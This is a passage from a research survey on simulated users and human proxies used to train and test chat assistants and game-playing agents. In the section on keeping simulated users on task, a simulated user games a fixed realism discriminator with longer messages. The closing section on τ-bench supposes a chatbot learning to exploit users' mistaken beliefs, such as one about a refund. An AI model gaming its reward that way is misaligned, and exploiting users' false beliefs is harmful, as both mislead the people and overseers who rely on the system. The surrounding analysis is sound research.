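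The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. The simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely got angry.

Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index of how closely each simulated user resembled people. A comparison between two groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100, the best simulated user scored 76.0, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues put this down to its difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b had learned from people's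 chats with ChatGPT, which prepared it poorly for scripted tasks such as returning a pair of shoes.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks, with about 40 people in most groups. The study used three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those where the agent always failed with a simulated user to those where it always succeeded, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. With American participants, the average was 45.2%, only 4.8 percentage points lower, but the average gap within a difficulty level was 15.1 points. People succeeded 31% of the time on tasks that the simulated user always failed, and 39% of the time on tasks where the simulated user's success rate was 60%.

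Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. Each level was based on five runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Chance explains less of the gap on the middling tasks.

Success rates also differed between groups, which the average did not show. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. Testing or training a chatbot with only one simulated user would have missed this difference.

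*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the range of users' behaviour instead of the success rate. It tested 24 simulated users against 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background and reacted to replies, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups. For coding, two sets of real users were 0.03 apart, while the closest simulated user was 0.25 from the real ones. For writing, the figures were 0.02 and 0.41, and the closest simulated user was UserLM-8b, although its training data overlapped with the test data.

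Recent models sometimes err by being less agreeable than the users they simulate. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. People who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message from the same point, it pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

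As a simulated user, Luna responded mostly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken claim, real users objected 12% of the time and Luna objected 58% of the time, even though Luna was playing the person who had made the claim. Luna is too well informed to behave like the person it represents. A chatbot trained with it might come to rely on users to catch its mistakes, which real users seldom do. The pattern varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 changed their behaviour after a challenge about as much as people did, but pushed back far more often overall. Language models made all the judgements about who was right and who was pushing back.

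### Keeping a realistic user on task

Prompted assistants follow the task but don't sound like people, while models trained on real messages sound like people but wander off the task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to get both by starting with a clone of WildChat users and improving it with reinforcement learning. The reward for a simulated conversation is

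quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is zero if the model copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and one otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task that the user has conveyed. Termination rewards stopping once the user has conveyed everything and penalises stopping earlier. Naturalness is one if a second network, the discriminator, classifies the user's messages as a real person's.

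When Gul and colleagues left the discriminator fixed, the simulated user learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulated user's latest conversations.

The finished model, UserLM-2.0, produced a conversation that was both complete and natural for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier model. The naturalness standard was fairly lenient, since a conversation had to fool only one of three detectors.

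Human judges can also mistake a simulated user for a real one. In *TRACER* (2026), people read one real and one simulated conversation and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when the model had been trained for the role. However, the judges were reading finished conversations. An assistant in training will try replies that no real user in the recordings received, and a convincing transcript is weak evidence of how the simulated user would react to those replies.

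### Whether a more realistic user trains a better chatbot

Suh and colleagues trained chatbots with different simulated users and compared each chatbot with the untrained one on a test built from real WildChat conversations. The chatbot trained with a language model role-playing the user throughout won 55% of the time. The win rate was 60% when the role-play opened with a real person's first message, and 61% when the role-playing model was also given a personality, such as that of an impatient user. The chatbot trained with a user model fitted to real messages won 68% of the time.

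Using a larger model to role-play the user made no significant difference, but enlarging the fitted user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the chatbot trained with it from 68% to 75%. This test somewhat favours the fitted model, because the test and the model's training data both drew on WildChat. The study with 283 people is better evidence, and in it the chatbot trained with the fitted user also beat the one trained with the simplest role-playing user, 57% to 43%.

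Suh and colleagues also tested each chatbot with users it had not met in training. The table gives language-model judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained chatbot | Trained with the simplest role-playing user | Trained with the fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| User fitted to different conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

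The two trained chatbots looked equally good when tested with the role-playing user and differed only when tested with the fitted users. The shortfall of a chatbot trained with the second role-playing version grew as conversations got longer, much as a clone's errors compound in a game. Training with the fitted user helped most in creative writing and role play. It made no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person.

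*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use software tools. Agents trained with a small user model, which was itself trained on human conversations, outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for all nine test users that the agents had not trained with, but those users were also language models.

Making the simulated user less helpful is not enough by itself to prepare an agent for uninformative users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varied how much of the user's reply reached the agent during training and kept everything else fixed. None of the schedules it tested prepared the agent better than training with informative users did. Removing information at random makes the task harder without teaching the agent what people tend to leave out.

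### An assistant trained on varied synthetic users

A language model can also help people in a physical task or a game. In *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-Set Embodied Assistance* (March 2026), Tambwekar, DeCastro and colleagues trained a Llama model, which takes both images and text, to watch someone play a version of Overcooked and correct their mistakes. The model either writes advice or names the action the player should take next.

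The researchers wrote five simple programs to act as players, each with its own priorities, such as always preparing steak before soup. They then gave the programs defects, such as failing to detect a full pot or treating only one dish as worth serving. The programs also acted at random 20% of the time. They played in 450 kitchens, and the training data covered 17 categories, including "no defect".

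The main test used defects missing from this training. The table shows how often the advice addressed the defect, as judged by GPT-4o, and how often the model named the right next action.

| Assistant | Advice | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-4o with a written summary of the play | 56% | 20% |
| Trained model, no examples of the new defects | 34% | 40% |
| Trained model, ten examples of each new defect | 78% | 55% |

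Varied synthetic players only partly prepared the model for new kinds of mistakes. Without examples, its advice was better than plain GPT-4o's but worse than that of GPT-4o with a summary, although GPT-4o also had a list of the possible defects. With new recipes, its advice was never right before it saw examples and was right 86% of the time afterward. Some of the new defects also closely resembled old ones, as serving only steak resembles serving only soup.

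Tambwekar and colleagues did not test the model on recordings of real people. The synthetic players also never received the advice, so the study can't show whether the advice would have improved anyone's play. To test that, the simulated human would have to receive the advice and sometimes misunderstand or ignore it.

### Where the parallel with games breaks down

Most of the human models used in games have a counterpart in chat. An assistant prompted to act as a user resembles a planner that pursues a known goal too efficiently, and UserLM-8b is a behavioural clone. UserLM-2.0 resembles anchored search, since it starts from a clone and pursues a goal but is penalised for unhumanlike behaviour. Populations of simulated users may also help, as Mehri and colleagues found that combining two with different habits came closer to real users than either did alone.

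Unlike an Overcooked agent trained by self-play, which has no information about people, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That is why a real first message and a line about personality were enough to make a role-playing user more useful. But post-training makes the model write more like an assistant. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the role-playing user and the chatbot came from the same family of post-trained models, so their practice was a little like self-play between two assistants.

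Researchers have far more data for chat than for Overcooked. The original behavior-cloned Overcooked partners learned from about eight games each, while UserLM-8b learned from about 344,000 conversations. Those conversations show how people wrote to older versions of ChatGPT, and people may write differently to a chatbot that asks more questions or works alone for an hour.

Words can also reveal a goal much more directly than actions can. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people and simulated users carried out tasks in virtual worlds with an assistant they could talk to. People mostly worked in silence, and they announced their next action in 1% of their remarks, compared with 24% for simulated users, though the human figure comes from only 154 remarks. An assistant that trains with a user who narrates every step never has to learn to infer the goal from the user's actions, which was the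 main skill the Minecraft assistant needed.

Finally, conversations, unlike games, have no built-in score. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the right records in the database, and Zhou and colleagues compared that check with people's judgements. People considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Sometimes the check is too strict because there was another acceptable way to solve the problem. At other times the person may be wrong, believing that a refund went through when it did not. A chatbot trained to please the user would learn to exploit such mistaken beliefs, while one trained on the check alone would be penalised for good solutions that the check's designers had not thought of.

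## Testing assistants with human proxies and with people

Researchers often train dozens of versions of an assistant, far more than they can test with people. They therefore run most tests with human proxies, which are simulated people kept out of training. A proxy test estimates J(π_P, π_R), the average shared reward that the assistant π_R earns with one fixed proxy π_P. The test takes little time or money, and anyone who has the proxy can repeat it. But the aim is an assistant that does well with the people who will use it, and a proxy can differ from them in ways that don't show up in the score.

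### What a high proxy score can mean

In Overcooked, the training partner and the proxy are usually two clones made in the same way from one small set of recordings, as in the 2019 study. Splitting the recordings between the two clones doesn't help with mistakes caused by the cloning method, because both are likely to make those mistakes.

In the earlier example, an assistant learns to block a corridor. No recorded pair ever did this, so neither half of the recordings shows how people react. If the training clone reacts by putting its onion on a convenient counter, the proxy may well do the same. The assistant might then score 200 with the clone, 190 with the proxy and 120 with a person, who waits instead. The small drop from 200 to 190 would show only that the clone and the proxy are alike, not that the assistant copes well with new partners.

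Knott and colleagues measured average reward with 20 held-out human models, half of them clones and half hand-written planners. An agent trained with the same half-and-half mixture earned much more than one trained only with clones, but it did no better on separate tests of particular situations. They think it most likely earned more because its training partners matched the test partners.

### People adapt to the agent

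People adapt quickly to an unfamiliar partner. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to people's understanding of which basic skills carry over from one partner to another, such as dribbling in basketball. In the 2019 user study, people learned a self-play agent's fixed route to the serving counter and kept out of its way, whereas the study's human proxy did not adapt from one game to the next.

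Suppose that a person and a rigid agent deliver 4 soups a minute for the first two minutes, while the person learns the agent's habits, and 7 a minute after that. With a flexible agent, the person delivers 8 a minute from the start. Testing with a proxy that never adapts would give rates of 4 and 8 however long the test lasted. A one-minute test with people would give the same rates, but a ten-minute test would give averages of 6.4 and 8.

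The score makes the rigid agent look better than it is here because the person does all the adjusting. Someone who uses the same assistant every day may not mind adjusting and will care most about the later minutes, but the first minute matters more when many new people each use the assistant briefly. A single average combines early and later performance, weighted by how long the researchers let people play.

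### Whether proxies rank agents as people do

Proxy scores can be wrong in absolute terms and still rank agents correctly, and in some studies they mostly did. Strouse and colleagues found that, with both the proxy and people, Fictitious Co-Play scored highest, the clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent, and leaving the less skilled partners out of training hurt performance. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the same agent came first in all five kitchens, whether the partners were proxies or people.

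The ranking was less reliable when several good agents were being compared. In *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 145 people played with seven agents in two kitchens. For five of the agents, the study compared the ranking from people with the rankings from three kinds of simulated partner. One of the five, COLE, keeps adding partners to its population during training.

| Kitchen and test partner | Hidden-utility | Maximum-entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Rank correlation with people |
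|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring: human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring: self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Coordination Ring: partners with private rewards | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Counter Circuit: human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
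| Counter Circuit: self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Counter Circuit: partners with private rewards | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. With only five agents, high values can easily arise by chance. A random order would reach 0.90 about one time in 24, and 0.60 about one time in six. Self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, which accounts for much of the agreement. In Counter Circuit, the proxy reversed the order of the top three agents.

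That reversal may not be due to chance. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the hidden-utility agent's advantage in Counter Circuit also appeared with people but not with clones. An agent that has learned to cope with unusual partners gains little from that skill when tested with clones that rarely do anything unusual.

The partners with private rewards came closest to people's rankings, and building them takes no human recordings. Wang and colleagues built these partners much as hidden-utility self-play does, then trained a best response to each and kept a set of partners whose best responses differed widely. The agent π_R's result with partner π_k is

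J(π_k, π_R) / J(π_k, BR(π_k))

where BR(π_k) is the best response to that partner. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a clumsy partner who could reach 80 with ideal help, and 60 with an expert who could reach 240. An ordinary average treats the two scores as equal, but these ratios are 0.75 and 0.25.

The final figure averages only the middle half of the results, which makes it more stable but leaves out the partners with whom the agent did worst. The hidden-utility agent had also trained with partners similar to those in the test, which could favour it. In Coordination Ring, it ranked one place higher with these test partners than with people.

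An even easier check is to pair agents from separate training runs of the same method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) argues that agents that fail with each other are unlikely to succeed with people. Failing this check is a good reason to reject an agent, but passing it is only weak evidence that the agent will work well with people.

### Unit tests for rare situations

Average scores can also miss rare failures. If an agent gets stuck in one game in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it never gets stuck in a 300-game study, but it would get stuck about 1,000 times a day if people played a million games daily. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having people play with their agents, but differences between people made the results too noisy without a huge sample.

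Some researchers tested agents with unit tests, which programmers use to check that code gives the right output in chosen cases. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right behaviour is obvious to a person.

| Kind of test | Example | To pass, the agent must |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Partner's behaviour | The agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup | Move out of the way |
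| Partner's behaviour, with memory | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

In tests of unusual states, the right action hardly depends on who the partner is. In the memory tests, the agent can recognise the problem only from the partner's earlier moves. The researchers ran each test 50 times with varied starting positions and recorded the share of successes. They used four new kitchens to avoid tailoring the tests to kitchens they already knew well.

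The hand-written planner passed 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. It has almost no memory, so an agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without remembering anything. The agents trained by reinforcement learning had memory but passed fewer of the memory tests.

Knott and colleagues used the tests to compare several ways of making trained agents more robust:

- **A better human model.** Clones behave oddly in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers wrote a planner with human-like limits, such as pauses and short-sightedness. Agents that trained with one such planner passed more tests of unusual states than agents that trained with one clone. The advantage disappeared when both kinds of agent started their training games from states in recorded human play.
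- **More varied human models.** Training with 20 clones instead of one raised both the pass rates and the average reward, although the clones differed only in their random starting weights. Training with 20 hand-written planners had no benefit or made things worse, possibly because they differed too much for the agent to learn to work with them all.
- **More varied starting states.** As mentioned earlier, starting from recorded human play raised pass rates without raising average reward.

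Larger populations helped slowly, up to the largest one tested, which had 500 partners. No trained agent scored above 65%.

The pass rates cover only situations that the researchers thought of, excluding any where the right action was debatable, so even a perfect score would not prove that an agent was robust. Nobody has shown how well the pass rates predict performance with people.

No later agent seems to have a published score on this set of tests. Knott and colleagues suggested training in many kitchens as a next step. Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have since done so, but judged their agents by scores and people's ratings. The closest successor is *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), which extends Overcooked to 22 layouts and tests separately whether language-model agents can decide when and how to adapt to a partner.

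### Shared proxies for Hanabi

Overcooked proxies usually come from a handful of games. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, had 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from the website hanab.live. Players there follow the H-Group conventions, a documented system for what hints mean. The researchers built two proxies for each number of players, in two steps:

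1. They trained a clone with memory to predict a player's next action from everything that player had seen and done so far.
2. Copies of the clone then played together for five billion steps and improved by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original clone.

The second step minimises

(1 − λ) L_PPO + λ KL(π_BC ‖ π_P)

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, π_BC is the original clone and π_P is the proxy. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. The method has the same aim as KL-anchored search but changes the policy through training, so the proxy needs no search during play.

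Without this step, the clones would have been unreliable test partners. Pairs of clones lost all their points in 11 to 18% of games, and teams of three did so in 66 to 76%. For the finished proxies, the rate was below 0.4% in every case. The average score for pairs rose from about 19 to about 23.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies still played like people. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves in held-out human games, compared with 67% for the clones. They gave hints about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about the cards they played. They also worked well with the clones, whereas a version trained without the penalty did not. In one game that the researchers examined move by move, most moves followed the conventions, and most mistakes looked like those of a person confusing one convention with another.

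These checks compare the proxies with recordings, or with clones of the people in them. No one played with the proxies, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that only such play could ultimately validate them. The proxies remember the game so far, so an odd move by their partner can change what they do next. But they learned how to respond from games between people who shared a system of conventions, and they remember nothing from one game to the next. They also represent players' better games, because the lowest score in the two-player data was 1 and no game in it ended in zero after three wrong plays.

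The researchers keep the proxies on their own server. Anyone who wants to test an agent must register the experiment in advance and then receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. If the proxies were freely available, people could train agents with them, and a high score might show only that an agent suited those particular networks. The researchers also released only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

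The table gives the results at the challenge's launch in 2025, including each agent's cross-entropy on human moves.

| Agent | Average score, two players | Cross-entropy, two players | Average score, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | 1.33 | – |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.4 | 10.82 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 3.52 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 7.81 | 12.9 |
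| Anchored self-play, using the released games | 12.8 | 0.96 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 12.60 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.9 | – | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | – | 14.4 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | 22.6 | 5.00 | 18.8 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.8 | 0.54 | 20.9 |

Off-belief learning uses no human data. It first trains an agent to take its partner's actions at face value, then trains further agents that infer gradually more from them. It beat every two-player method that used the small set of released games. The agent trained to imitate those games predicted people best among the agents trained without the full data, yet it scored worst, so predicting people well is not enough to play well with them.

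The best response to a clone of the full data did almost as well as the proxies did with each other. But that clone and the proxies learned from the same games, so this high score, too, may partly reflect the similarity between the two models. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and is now well behind the best models, so its scores don't show how those models would do.

### Human habits that a clone can lose

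A human proxy can resemble people overall but lack a particular habit of theirs. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) presents a way to look for such habits in Hanabi. For each card played, the method calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If plays fail less often than predicted, the players are probably conveying extra information through conventions.

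One such convention is the finesse. A player gives a hint about one card, and the partner understands it as a signal to play a different card that has received no hints. In a sample of games from hanab.live, people made 193 such plays after colour hints. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed.

Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games. It learned the most common convention, playing a card as soon as the partner hints its colour. But when the hint was about a different card, its plays failed 5.7 percentage points more often than the literal prediction, though the estimate is uncertain. People's plays in the released games failed 40 to 49 points less often than the same prediction. A clone of an off-belief agent, trained in the same way, kept that agent's conventions, so the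 loss was not simply a general weakness of cloning.

Plays that follow a hint about a different card make up only about 2% of people's plays in those games, so losing them hardly changes a clone's average accuracy. Losing them could still distort a test, because the clone would misread an assistant's finesses and the assistant would seem to be making mistakes. The test would also fail to show when an assistant could not understand finesses.

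Off-belief agents rarely make such plays, so their high score in the challenge might not carry over fully to people. That depends on whether the official proxies have lost the finesse too. The proxies learned from many times more games than this clone and had further training, so they may have kept more of it.

### Designing a study with people

The 2019 user study was between-subjects, meaning each person played with one type of agent. The later studies of Fictitious Co-Play, blocked states and the Minecraft assistant were within-subjects, so each person played with every agent.

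Whether each person plays with one agent or both greatly affects how many people a study needs. Suppose people's average scores vary with a standard deviation of 40, and each person's games vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 20. Two agents differ by 10 points, and the researchers want a standard error of 5 on that difference. If each person plays one game with one agent, they need 160 people per agent, or 320 in all. If each person plays one game with each agent, differences in skill cancel out and they need only 32 people in all.

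In a within-subjects study, the order in which people play with the agents can affect the results. People improve with practice, so later agents get more skilled partners. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of both the agents and the kitchens, which evens this out on average. But what people learn from one agent can still affect how they treat the next. Someone who has just spent a minute giving way to an inflexible agent may keep giving way to a flexible one. Comparing only each person's first game would avoid this, but the study would then be between-subjects again, with few games.

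Practice before the scored games also reduces order effects. Strouse and colleagues began with a short tutorial on preparing a dish, and Wang and colleagues began with an unscored warm-up game. Both studies then used games of about a minute, so they mostly measured how well people work with an agent they have just met. Wang and colleagues also identified the agents only by hat colour, so method names could not influence people's rankings.

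The speed of the game affects how much a person can contribute. The game ran at 5 steps a second in the Fictitious Co-Play study, nearly 7 in the study by Wang and colleagues, and 10 in the TALENTS study. Someone who makes 3.5 actions a second, about what people managed in the TALENTS study, can act on 70% of the steps at the slowest speed and 35% at the fastest. An agent that acts on every step would do much more of the work in the faster game, and might score well with hardly any cooperation. Differences in speed also make scores from different studies hard to compare.

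The score doesn't show how the work was divided, so researchers add other measures. The Minecraft study counted the blocks that people placed and broke, a rough measure of their effort. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports collisions per delivery and people's seven-point ratings of how smoothly each game went. Collisions per delivery is not fully independent of the score, because it falls when a pair delivers more soup, even if the number of collisions stays the same.

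Researchers can also ask people which agent they would rather play with, and their preferences can differ from the scores. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, the clone-trained agent and the agent from a population that had learned together did not differ significantly in soups delivered, but people preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003).
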